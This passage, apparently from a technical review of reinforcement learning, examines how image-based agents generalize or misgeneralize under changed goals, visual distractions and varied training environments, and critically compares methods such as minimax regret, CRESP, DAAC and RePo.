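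In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent took the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a policy that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right took it in 55.50%. They think the difference of 3.63 percentage points comes from avoiding monsters and pits, and they show a case where the trained agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. A success rate near 60% is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline. The large number of training levels did not help, because the coin was in its usual position in all of them.

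Armstrong and colleagues are partly based at a company, Aligned AI, and were promoting its proprietary method as a solution. The method uses images from the changed levels, without rewards, to propose the coin and the end of the level as candidate goals. After a person chose the coin and the agent trained further in the changed levels, the agent took the coin in 71.70% of them. This is an improvement but not zero-shot transfer, and outsiders can't easily check a proprietary method.

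Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. The training data never separated colour from shape, so neither choice was an error by that standard. The result shows which feature this network and training method favoured.

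### How many levels have to break the pattern

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents ran past it much less often in the test levels. Higher percentages reduced the failures further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

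The maze task required more variation. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. An imperfect cue can still mislead an agent, and the amount of variation needed to stop the agent from relying on it depends on the task.

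Langosco and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 2%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested values in that range in three maze tasks of their own. They call a level *distinguishing* if following the wrong goal there reduces reward, and they varied the share of distinguishing levels, α, from 0.001% to 10%. The cheese usually lies in a corner in one task and on a dish in another. In the third, the agent collects keys to open chests, and an agent that values keys for their own sake does well as long as keys are scarce.

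When α is small, training can end with an agent that follows the wrong goal. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the wrong goal perfectly gets the best possible return on ordinary levels and falls short by at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, and α ≤ ε, it may stop at this agent, though it need not. At α = 0.01, for example, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

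Agents trained on levels drawn at random from the fixed mixture kept following the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal in the corner and key tasks. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, the return the agent misses in a level:

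G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Training minimises the largest regret that an adversary can produce by choosing levels, instead of maximising the average return. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps selecting those levels until the mouse goes to the cheese. In the idealised version, where the agent can observe which level it is in, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum also has an expected return within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels.

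Practical methods only approximate this. One stores high-regret levels and replays them, and another also edits them to produce similar ones. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. The strongest combination, which edits levels and calculates regret exactly, worked in all three tasks at every positive α, down to one level in 100,000. But calculating regret exactly requires a program that solves each maze, and such a program would rarely be available for a realistic task.

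With estimated regret, the same editing method did worse than ordinary training in the key task. The estimate compares the agent's current return with the best return it has ever had in that level. If the agent has never done well in a level, the estimate is far below its true regret, so the adversary passes over the levels that matter. When no distinguishing levels were available, regret-based selection succeeded only if the edits could create them. The agents in these experiments saw a grid of symbols rather than a rendered picture, so the thresholds may differ for agents that must also learn to interpret images.

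### Changing the look and keeping the game

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a platform game whose background, lighting, colours or characters can be changed separately without affecting the physics or rewards. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, and the two settings in each pair differ in a single visual parameter. Each visual setting of the game counts as one environment.

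Their analysis starts from the observation that a change of look acts on the outcome only through the agent's actions. A policy π picks an action a from an image o, but we can average over the images that a state s produces under a look x:

π_x(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · p(o | s, x)

The result is a policy over states. The generalization gap between two visual appearances equals the difference in return between two such policies in the same game. Harder obstacles or different rewards therefore cannot explain the gap, although they could in Procgen.

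Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents with PPO on single frames, with ten runs per pair, and tested them at regular intervals. An attempt at a level succeeds if the player covers 490 of the roughly 500 units covered in a perfect attempt.

| What changed | Pairs | Success with training look | Success with new look | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2.4% |
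| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30.5% |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4.0% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 20.8% |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 11.7% |

In many pairs the player still moves forward but doesn't finish. A filter that darkens the edges of the image cut the distance by 2.2% and the success rate by 80.0%. Adding seven shapes identical to the player's cut the distance by 12.8% and the success rate by 92.0%. The agent earns reward for each new stretch of ground, so if it gets stuck near the end it keeps much of its return, and return alone may not show that it failed to complete the task.

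Part of this contrast comes from how Cherepanov and colleagues measured it. They set the success threshold at 98% of a perfect run, so a small shortfall counts as complete failure. They also recorded the highest distance and the highest success separately over training, so the two values may come from different stages of the same training run. Using the highest test score also makes the agent look better than it would in practice, because someone deploying it would have to choose a version without seeing how well each one did under the new look.

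A fixed policy that always moves right and jumps succeeds in 59% of runs without using the image. Its return is very low, about −5,000, because the reward penalises jumps. Trained agents succeeded less often than this policy under every group of visual changes except changes to the player's appearance. With image filters, they succeeded in 11% of runs. The new images therefore triggered wrong actions as well as depriving the agents of information.

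The averages also conceal large differences within each group. Other characters walking about had almost no effect when they looked different from the player, or even when they looked like it in the case of animated skeletons, while the seven identical geometric shapes nearly eliminated success. Among backgrounds, the results depended heavily on what the agent had trained on:

| Training background | Test background | Fall in success rate |
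|---|---|---|
| black | purple, lime and indigo | 98.9% |
| red, green and blue | purple, lime and indigo | 18.8% |
| one photograph | another photograph | 9.6% |
| three photographs | another photograph | none |

Agents trained on three plain background colours transferred far better than agents trained on black alone. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of environments, because no agent trained on red alone, and black may be an unusually poor background to train on. Training on a single photograph was enough for most of the transfer to another photograph. A photograph contains many colours and textures, so it may partly substitute for several plain backgrounds.

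The agents trained on black probably weren't relying on a false cue when they failed, because a uniform black area contains no information about progress. Their failure on purple fits Park and colleagues' explanation that unfamiliar images push the encoder's output outside its usual range. KAGE-Bench identifies which visual change causes a failure, but not what the agent had learned.

Cherepanov and colleagues warn that the ranking of factors may differ for other agents. It may also depend on their choice of the 34 pairs, which they made after a trial with the same PPO agent, deliberately including severe and mild cases. When they covered a random rectangle of each training image with a random colour, the agent did better on seven of the eight hardest pairs, although large gaps remained.

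### Representations that hold too much or too little

When an agent fails after a visual change, its encoder may have discarded something the task requires. Or the encoder may have kept everything necessary, and the rest of the network may respond badly to extra details that came along with it. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these possibilities by retraining one part of the network at a time. They compare three agents in the test environment:

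- A trained entirely in the training environment.
- B keeps A's encoder, but its decision part, which turns the representation into actions, trains again in the test environment.
- C trains entirely in the test environment.

If V is each agent's return in the test environment, the loss V_C − V_A splits into two parts:

V_C − V_A = (V_C − V_B) + (V_B − V_A)

The first term is the *recognition regret*, the loss that remains because of A's encoder after the decision part has adapted. If it dominates, the representation is *under-specific*, meaning it holds too little information. The second term is the *decision regret*, the loss that retraining the decision part removes. If it dominates, the representation is *over-specific*, meaning it holds the necessary facts along with irrelevant ones that interfere with the decision part.

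Hüyük and colleagues use a maze with a locked door in one of three places. In training, the door and its key are red if the door is at the north end, green if it is in the centre and blue if it is at the south end, so the agent can solve every training maze from colour alone. In the test, the door and key are always grey. The researchers created different agents by altering what each one sees. For example, they surrounded the real door with false doors of the same colour, which leaves colour as the only clue.

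Hüyük and colleagues also modified the video game *Pong* in two ways. They added a progress bar that counts frames, which is enough on its own to play the game because this version is deterministic. They also put a distracting image beside the playing field, generated from the state of the game by one of two functions. In one test, they replaced these functions. In the other, they started the game from a new position while the bar still started from zero.

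| What the agent sees | Test | Total loss | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: everything | grey doors | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Maze: false doors added | grey doors | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Maze: no colours | grey doors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| *Pong*: everything | new starts | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| *Pong*: everything | new distractions | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| *Pong*: no frame counter | new distractions | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
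| *Pong*: frame counter only | new starts | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and rounding accounts for small discrepancies in the sums. An agent that saw only the playing field lost almost nothing in either *Pong* test.

The agents with restricted images illustrate the definitions more than they test them. An agent that sees only a frame counter can't represent the ball, so its representation has to be under-specific. The agents that saw everything are more informative, because their encoders could have kept or discarded the useful features. In *Pong*, nearly all of their loss was decision regret, meaning that the encoder had kept what the game required but the decision part had tied its actions to details that changed. The maze results support the same conclusion, but they varied widely between runs.

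Hüyük and colleagues tried to make the representation in the maze less over-specific by shrinking it from 64 numbers. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose and the total loss did not improve. The smaller representation kept the door's colour but lost its location. Recognition regret rose only slightly until the representation was down to 16 numbers, so a moderate reduction may still be a useful first step. The method requires training in the test environment, so it can diagnose a failure after the fact but not predict one.

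### How common such cues are without an experimenter

Planting a cue gives strong evidence about cause. Hüyük and colleagues put the misleading information in the maze's colour themselves, and agents that could not see the colour transferred without loss. But the cue they chose was easy to see and correct in every training maze. Ordinary training environments may contain weaker cues, or several that disagree with one another, and the experiment does not show how often an agent will meet a cue as reliable as the planted one.

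Two of the cues in these studies were already part of the games. The scoreboard came from the commercial game *Sonic*, and the coin's position came from the original CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure transfer to unseen levels. Its designers wanted existing algorithms to be able to learn the game, and they put the player at the far left and the coin at the far right. The coin was also at the right-hand end of the unseen levels, so an agent that just ran to the end could score well on the benchmark's test. Langosco and colleagues exposed this problem three years later by moving the coin.

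These cases show that false cues arise without anyone planting them, even in a benchmark for generalization. Researchers picked them as examples of the problem, so we can't infer from them how often it occurs. Estimating that would require a broad sample of ordinary training environments and a separate masking experiment for each likely cue. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Hiding the *Sonic* scoreboard raised reward by about a tenth, while the planted colours in the maze made the agent lose nearly all of its return.

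## Several distractions at once and the training objectives that absorb them

Outside the laboratory, a camera may shift while the light changes and people walk past in the background. Experiments that change one cue at a time can't show how these distractions combine. They also don't explain why some training methods store a distraction in the representation while others mostly leave it out. This difference depends largely on what the network has to predict during training.

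### Camera, colour and background together

In 2021, Stone and colleagues varied the camera pose, the colours of objects and the background video in six control tasks. A number between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the camera and colour changes. At 0.1, each camera angle can change by up to 9 degrees and each colour channel by up to a tenth of its range. They tested two algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, with and without random cropping, which shifts the training images slightly. Without cropping, neither algorithm did well even on images without distractions.

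The best agents trained only on clean images lost half their return at a distraction strength of 0.2 for the camera or 0.6 for colour. They were far more sensitive to backgrounds, where blending in less than 10% of a new video also halved their return. Training with distractions helped a good deal with backgrounds, less with the camera and hardly at all with colours.

The researchers then trained agents on all three distractions at once, with camera and colour strengths of 0.1 in the easy benchmark and 0.2 in the medium one. The table shows each algorithm's return under these distractions as a share of its return on clean images, using random cropping. "Moving" marks the dynamic distractions.

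| Algorithm and setting | Camera only | Colour only | Background only | Product of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, easy, still | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SAC, easy, moving | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| SAC, medium, still | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| SAC, medium, moving | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| QT-Opt, easy, still | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
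| QT-Opt, easy, moving | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| QT-Opt, medium, still | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| QT-Opt, medium, moving | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The combined result was worse than the product in all eight rows of the last two columns, so the distractions did not each independently remove a fixed fraction of the return. The same was true in eight more cases with a second form of cropping. The shortfall was largest with moving distractions. In the last row, QT-Opt's return fell from 820 on clean images to 103, whereas the product would give about 320.

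Comparing the combined loss with the sum of the separate losses is a stricter test. For QT-Opt in the easy, moving setting, the separate losses were 20%, 3% and 13%, which add up to 36%, while the combined loss was 58%. The combined loss exceeded the sum in only about half of the 16 comparisons, partly because the separate losses sometimes add up to more than 100%.

Some of the excess loss may come from averaging these figures over six tasks. Suppose camera movement reduced the return to zero on three tasks and did not affect the other three, while backgrounds did the opposite. Each distraction alone would halve the average return, so multiplying the two effects would give a quarter of the original. The combined return would actually be zero, even though the distractions never interacted within a task. The tasks did respond differently to distractions. In the easy setting, QT-Opt scored 711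 with still distractions and 393 with moving ones on a finger-spinning task, but 181 and 428 on a reaching task.

The scores can also fall only so far. Stone and colleagues trained a "blind" agent whose camera faced away from the scene, and in the medium, moving setting the other agents barely beat it. For all agents, the distractions were of the same kinds and strengths in training and testing, and training stopped after 500,000 steps. The experiment therefore measures how well agents learn under combined distractions within that budget, not how well they transfer to new ones.

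Clean-image results predicted these scores poorly. SAC and QT-Opt scored 836 and 820 on clean images, but 182 and 317 in the easy, still setting.

### How a moving background enters the representation

Many methods train the encoder on an extra prediction task in addition to reward maximisation. Predicting the next observation is a natural choice, because it requires knowledge of the body's physics. In logarithms, though, the transition formula of Wang and colleagues is a sum of two terms, one for the body and one for the background:

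log pᵉ(o′, r | o, a) = log p(s′, r | s, a) + log qᵉ(x′ | x)

A model that predicts whole observations gets credit for both terms. Suppose its representation contains the latent state s but nothing about the distraction x. It can predict the walker's next position as well as anyone could, but it has to guess the next background frame without knowing the current one. The average cost of this is

H(x′) − H(x′ | x)

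where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The difference is the amount of information one background frame gives about the next. It is zero for random noise that changes completely at every step, and also for a single photograph that never changes, since there is nothing to predict. It is large for an ordinary video, in which each frame resembles the one before. Ordinary videos are therefore exactly the kind of distraction that this objective pushes into the representation.

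With mixed distractions, qᵉ differs between environments, so the model also benefits from recognising which video is playing. For m equally common videos, this benefit is at least log₂ m bits per prediction, which is 1 bit for two videos, 1.6 for three and 5.9 for sixty. More training videos weaken any chance correlation between one background and reward, but under this objective they also increase the benefit of encoding the background. In a representation of 50 numbers, that may leave less capacity for encoding the walker.

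Avoiding pixel prediction does not necessarily solve the problem. In a *contrastive* objective, the network is given one observation and must pick a later observation from the same episode out of a batch of candidates. If there are two training videos, the network can eliminate about half the candidates by recognising the background, without using any information about the walker.

### Predicting rewards for a fixed series of actions

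Rewards do not have this problem, because they depend on s and the action but not on x. *Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact in characteristic reward sequence prediction (CRESP), which Wang and colleagues extended in 2023. The CRESP network takes one observation o and the next T actions as input and predicts the T rewards that follow.

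The list of actions is essential. Without it, the network would have to predict the rewards that the agent's own policy will earn. The policy chooses each later action from a later image, so if it responds to the background, the rewards depend on the background too. Once the actions are fixed, the background can no longer affect them. The starting state and the actions determine how the body moves, and the movement determines the rewards:

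p(r | o, a) = p(r | s, a)

Here r and a are whole sequences. A walker in a given pose has the same prediction target whether the background is a beach or a street.

CRESP predicts the probability distribution of the reward sequence rather than its average. It does this through the *characteristic function*, which identifies a distribution uniquely:

φ(ω) = E[exp(i⟨ω, r⟩)]

In this formula, ω is a list of T numbers, i is the square root of −1, and ⟨ω, r⟩ is a discounted sum of the rewards weighted by ω. A single reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has the same average as one that is always 0.5. But with no discount, the characteristic function φ at ω = π is 0 for the first reward and i for the second, so a network that predicts φ has to distinguish them. Training draws 256 random values of ω for each example. The network predicts the cosine and sine of ⟨ω, r⟩, and training updates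 the encoder to reduce the prediction errors.

Yang and colleagues took the action sequences from the agent's stored experience rather than choosing them in advance, and the agent had chosen each action after seeing the latest image. This does no harm in a deterministic simulator, because the state and the actions determine the rewards. If the physics is random, however, a recorded action can carry information about what happened after the first observation, and the background may have influenced that action. Yang and colleagues call their use of stored data an approximation.

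A more basic limitation is that CRESP removes the background from the target but not from the input. The formal definition requires a representation from which the network can work out the reward distribution for every action sequence, and a complete copy of the image meets this requirement. The objective does not penalise the encoder for keeping the background, and with a finite set of recordings the network can still exploit chance correlations between video frames and rewards.

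### The value bound at the settings used

Both papers give a bound on what an agent loses by acting on a representation that predicts T rewards perfectly:

0 ≤ V\*(o) − V_Φ(o) ≤ 2γᵀ r̄ / (1 − γ)

V\* is the best possible discounted return from observation o, and V_Φ is the best discounted return possible for an agent that sees only the representation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less, and r̄ is the largest possible absolute value of a reward. The argument is that this agent can match the best policy for T steps. The bound then covers the worst case after those steps, in which the best policy earns r̄ at every step and the agent earns −r̄.

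CRESP uses γ = 0.99 and T = 5, which gives a bound of about 190 r̄. But no two policies can differ in return by more than 2r̄/(1 − γ) = 200 r̄, so the theorem rules out only the top 5% of the range of possible losses. CRESP-T, the 2023 extension, adds a transformer network and uses T = 2, which raises the bound to 196 r̄.

For the control tasks, the bound is even less informative. Rewards there lie between 0 and 1, so discounted returns lie between 0 and 100, and no loss can exceed 100. A version of the bound for non-negative rewards would give 95. Reducing it to 10 would require T of about 230, but in the cart-and-pole swing-up task the agent makes only 125 decisions per episode, because it repeats each action for eight simulator steps. The theorem shows that longer predictions are better in principle, but only experiments can justify predicting two or five rewards.

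### A comparison of the prediction tasks

Wang and colleagues compared five training objectives on cart-and-pole swing-up and a running cheetah. They trained each agent with two background videos and tested it on unseen ones. They ran each setting three times and varied the prediction length from 1 to 7.

| Objective | What the encoder learns from |
|---|---|
| Reward prediction | The next T rewards, given the actions |
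| Transition prediction | Picking out the observation T steps later |
| Both | The two tasks above together |
| Both, with bisimulation | The same, plus a rule that places observations close together if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states |
| CRESP | The distribution of the next T rewards, given the actions |

CRESP did best overall. Reward prediction beat transition prediction at every length, and combining the two did worse than reward prediction alone. The bisimulation method came last. The order of the first three fits the factorization, since the objectives that depend on the next observation transferred less well. The bisimulation result is harder to interpret, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the method may need a better way to learn the distances.

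This experiment is small, and an earlier version gave a slightly different result. In 2022, Yang and colleagues found that adding transition prediction hurt performance on the cart-and-pole task at every length except five, the length CRESP uses. Among other differences, the earlier version predicted the next observation, while the later one predicted the observation T steps ahead. The harm from transition prediction may therefore depend on how a method implements it.

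Yang and colleagues also published numerical scores for reward prediction and CRESP on the cart-and-pole task, again from three runs:

| Rewards predicted | Reward prediction | CRESP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 ± 85 | 616 ± 155 |
| 3 | 645 ± 55 | 666 ± 42 |
| 5 | 575 ± 111 | 687 ± 50 |
| 7 | 654 ± 97 | 667 ± 43 |

CRESP's average lead is about 34 points, but nearly all of it comes from the third row, where plain reward prediction had its worst result. At the other three lengths, the lead averages about 8 points, far less than the variation between runs. The length of five was chosen because it performed best in tests like these, so that row may also somewhat overstate CRESP's advantage.

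It isn't obvious why predicting a distribution should help here, because the suite's physics is deterministic. A given state and action sequence lead to one reward sequence, so there is little randomness to model. Yang and colleagues noticed that predicting separate rewards worked slightly better than predicting their sum, and suggested that targets with more dimensions carry more useful information. This may also explain CRESP's lead, if the lead is real. With only two tasks and three runs, the evidence that reward targets beat transition targets is suggestive, and the evidence that CRESP beats plain reward prediction is weaker.

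### What the critic has to know about a level

Even without an extra prediction task, level-specific details can enter the representation through the critic. In the SAC agents above, only the critic trains the shared encoder, while in PPO the critic and policy commonly train it together. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that sharing an encoder between the policy and critic causes overfitting, because predicting value requires more information than choosing an action.

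One example is the Procgen game Ninja, which gives a reward of 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing before. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of player, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. A trained agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, the opening position is worth 7.9 points in the black level and 6.1 in the blue one. The correct action in both is to move right. The critic can predict both values correctly only if it tells the levels apart, and the background is an easy way to do so. A policy that uses the same representation may then come to depend on the background.

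In games like Ninja, the observation does not determine the latent state, because the rest of the level is off-screen. This problem is probably more serious there than in the control tasks with independent videos, where a critic that has the body's state does not need the background.

Training separate policy and value networks does not work well on its own, because the policy's learning signal is too weak and noisy to train an encoder from images. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, therefore also trains the policy network to predict an action's *advantage* instead of value. The advantage is how much more return the action brings than following the current policy. Two levels of different lengths can have different values but similar advantages. A second version, IDAAC, also discourages the policy's encoder from revealing which of two observations in an episode came first.

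The agents trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per method. The scores below are relative to PPO, which scores 100.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC, which alters training images | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG, which separates the networks but still teaches the policy network to predict value | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
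| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC beat PPG on unseen levels even though PPG did better on the training levels, as would be expected if value prediction makes the policy overfit. According to the text, DAAC and IDAAC beat all other methods on both sets of levels, but PPG's higher training score contradicts this. The extra step in IDAAC added only 1.4 points, well within the variation of about 6 points between runs.

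In tests on four games, DAAC did worse on unseen levels when its policy network predicted value instead of advantage, even with a separate critic. A single network that predicted both value and advantage also did worse than DAAC. So neither a better critic nor advantage prediction alone explains DAAC's results.

A third, weaker piece of evidence comes from Raileanu and Fergus, who trained PPO on 200 to 10,000 levels and found that agents with larger critic errors did better on unseen levels. But training on more levels makes value harder to predict and also improves transfer, so this correlation could arise even if the critic did no harm.

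Later work confirmed part of the explanation. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much information PPO's representations hold about which Procgen training level the agent is in. Compared with a shared representation, a separate one for the policy held 20% less of this information and a separate one for the critic held 35% more. They also proved a bound on the generalization gap:

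gap ≤ √(2D² I / m)

Here D is the range of possible returns, I is the information that the policy's representation holds about the level, and m is the number of training levels. A 20% drop in I lowers the bound by about 11%. If the representation identifies every training level perfectly, the bound is 23% of D with 200 levels and 86% of D with three. Identifying levels can therefore do more harm when there are few of them, although an upper bound does not show that it will.

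In one of their measurements, the policy's representation held 37% more information about value after separation, which fits less well with the original explanation. Garcin and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether teaching the policy network to predict value helps or hurts. The harm may come from the level-specific details that the network uses to predict value, while value information that holds across levels may be harmless or even useful. The underlying conflict remains a standard concern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that a shared representation can become good at predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

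### Limiting what the model takes from each image

The experiments with CRESP suggest dropping transition prediction. *RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) keeps it but changes what the model has to predict. RePo learns a compact internal state z, from which it predicts rewards and its own next internal state, without reconstructing images. It is trained to keep as much information about rewards as possible while limiting the information that z takes from the observations.

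To enforce the limit, RePo makes two predictions of the next internal state. The first, p, uses the new image, and the second, q, uses only the previous internal state and the action. Training penalises the difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL( p(z′ | z, a, o′) ‖ q(z′ | z, a) )

Suppose a television in the background switches to a new scene. If z contains the television picture, p changes in a way that q could not predict, and the penalty rises. Leaving the picture out of z means p and q can agree. The position of the robot's body also comes from the image, but it is worth keeping because it helps to predict reward and is largely predictable from the previous state and the action.

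Zhu and colleagues point out that a complete copy of the image meets the requirements of two earlier methods, bisimulation and DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and transitions. Such a copy also satisfies CRESP's formal definition. RePo, however, penalizes the copy for everything in it that the model could not predict.

However, the penalty also has a gap, because it applies to unpredictable rather than irrelevant information. A still photograph is penalised when it first appears, but after that z already contains it and q can predict it perfectly. The same would be true of a single training video that the model has memorised. RePo should therefore be best at discarding varied, unpredictable backgrounds, which training in one or a few environments may not provide.

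In six control tasks with natural videos playing in the background, RePo learned faster and reached higher returns than six other methods, including Dreamer, a well-known method that reconstructs images. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot to cross a furnished room in which two televisions played random videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none. RePo's performance depended heavily on the information limit, which therefore needs careful tuning.

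These results show that a model can learn to predict transitions without filling its representation with the background. Zhu and colleagues did not compare RePo with CRESP, and the two also learn policies differently, so the results don't show that RePo is better. They also don't show zero-shot transfer. Zhu and colleagues say that the encoder can behave erratically on backgrounds unlike those in training, even when z would otherwise ignore them. They therefore adjust the encoder in the new environment, using ten pairs of matching recordings from the old and new settings. In three tasks, this nearly restored the training performance within 50,000 steps.

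### When rewards are rare

Reward prediction works only if the rewards differ between observations. In Ninja, an agent that has never reached the goal has received only zero rewards. The correct prediction is a row of zeros for every image and action sequence, so an encoder that gives the same output for all images predicts perfectly.

The problem shrinks but does not disappear once the agent starts to succeed. With T = 5, only the last five observations in a successful 50-step run have a reward within the prediction window. The other 90% still have zeros as their target, so they don't teach the encoder to distinguish a bomb from a platform. Predicting further ahead would include more rewards, but Wang and colleagues found that CRESP-T did best when predicting only two rewards and transferred poorly with long reward sequences, which they attribute to the high variance of those sequences.

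A critic can learn from a distant reward because it predicts the whole discounted return. But that return also depends on how long the level is, and the critic may rely on the background to estimate the length. If all rewards are zero, RePo's objective favors a state z that carries no information, since such a state predicts the rewards correctly and incurs no penalty. Predicting whole images provides a learning signal at every step, but it also requires the state to encode the background.

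None of these studies directly tests how the objectives compare as rewards become rarer. The closest case is the ball-in-cup task, which gives reward only while the ball is in the cup. With two training videos, Yang and colleagues reported a return of 665 (standard deviation 185) on unseen backgrounds for CRESP and 570 (standard deviation 126) for DrQ, which uses random cropping without reward prediction. This is a mild test of rare rewards, because an agent that catches the ball early collects reward for most of the episode.

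## One, two and three training environments compared

Wang and colleagues tested how the number of training environments affects transfer. They trained agents with CRESP and several older methods in one, two and three environments, then tested them on distractions the agents had not seen. The experiment includes the increase from one environment to two, which matters most in the mathematical models, but other things changed along with the number of environments.

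### The scores

The agents learned six control tasks, including the cart and pole, the cheetah and the walker, with six random seeds per task and 500,000 training steps. In the background experiment, each training environment replaces the usual sky with one video clip, which starts from a random frame in every episode. Each test episode shows one of 30 other clips. In the colour experiment, the body's colours drift during each episode, within limits that differ between environments.

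The comparison covers CRESP, CRESP-T, DrQ, CURL and SAC. CURL trains the encoder to match two crops of the same image, and SAC is the algorithm that CRESP builds on. The table shows the mean return on unseen distractions over the six tasks, with standard errors.

| Distraction | Method | 1 environment | 2 environments | 3 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | CRESP-T | 454 ± 49 | 680 ± 54 | 672 ± 52 |
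| Backgrounds | CRESP | 439 ± 62 | 649 ± 55 | 674 ± 58 |
| Backgrounds | DrQ | 499 ± 47 | 566 ± 53 | 635 ± 58 |
| Backgrounds | CURL | 467 ± 56 | 533 ± 85 | 542 ± 65 |
| Backgrounds | SAC | 223 ± 24 | 191 ± 20 | 195 ± 22 |
| Colours | CRESP-T | 461 ± 58 | 560 ± 53 | 544 ± 51 |
| Colours | CRESP | 444 ± 55 | 526 ± 80 | 455 ± 61 |
| Colours | DrQ | 402 ± 61 | 350 ± 64 | 378 ± 68 |
| Colours | CURL | 266 ± 31 | 361 ± 62 | 317 ± 61 |
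| Colours | SAC | 161 ± 19 | 122 ± 21 | 118 ± 24 |

The percentages that Wang and colleagues put next to some of these scores compare methods trained with the same number of environments. For example, the +20% for CRESP-T with two videos means that its score of 680 is 20% above the 566 scored by DrQ, the best older method. CRESP-T's score with two videos is 50% higher than its own score with one video, when DrQ and CURL both beat it. The claim that CRESP-T gains 23.5% over CRESP with three colour environments is based on subtracting their leads over DrQ, 43.9% and 20.4%. The actual gain, from 455 to 544, is 20%.

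With backgrounds, DrQ gained about the same from the second video as from the third (67 and 69 points). CRESP-T gained 226 points from the second and nothing from the third. With colours, no method improved steadily. DrQ did best with one environment, and CRESP lost most of its gain from the second environment when a third was added. SAC's scores were low throughout. Stone and colleagues found that SAC without cropping did poorly even on clean images, so the SAC agent here probably never learned the tasks properly, and we can learn little about transfer from its scores.

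Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty. Of the changes between neighbouring columns, only the gains of CRESP and CRESP-T from the second video exceed twice their standard error, assuming that the reported standard errors are accurate and the runs are independent. DrQ's gain of 136 points from one video to three is about 1.8 standard errors, and no change in the colour rows reaches 1.5 standard errors. For comparison, CURL's average score with two videos is 481 in the 2022 version of the study and 533 in the later version, although the two versions used slightly different settings.

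### What else changed with the count

Only CRESP and CRESP-T show a clear jump in performance from one training environment to two. Wang and colleagues tuned both methods by training them in two environments and comparing returns on unseen distractions. They used these comparisons to choose how many rewards each method should predict and how large CRESP-T's transformer should be. In the 2022 version, Yang and colleagues left the older methods at their default settings. Part of the jump may therefore come from settings that happen to suit two environments.

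The choice of videos is a second problem. Each background environment is a single clip, so adding an environment also adds a particular clip. A nearly still landscape and a busy street could give quite different scores for "one environment". Wang and colleagues took the clips from the training part of DAVIS, a video collection, and do not mention drawing new ones for each seed. If all six seeds used the same clips, the standard errors do not include variation from the choice of clip.

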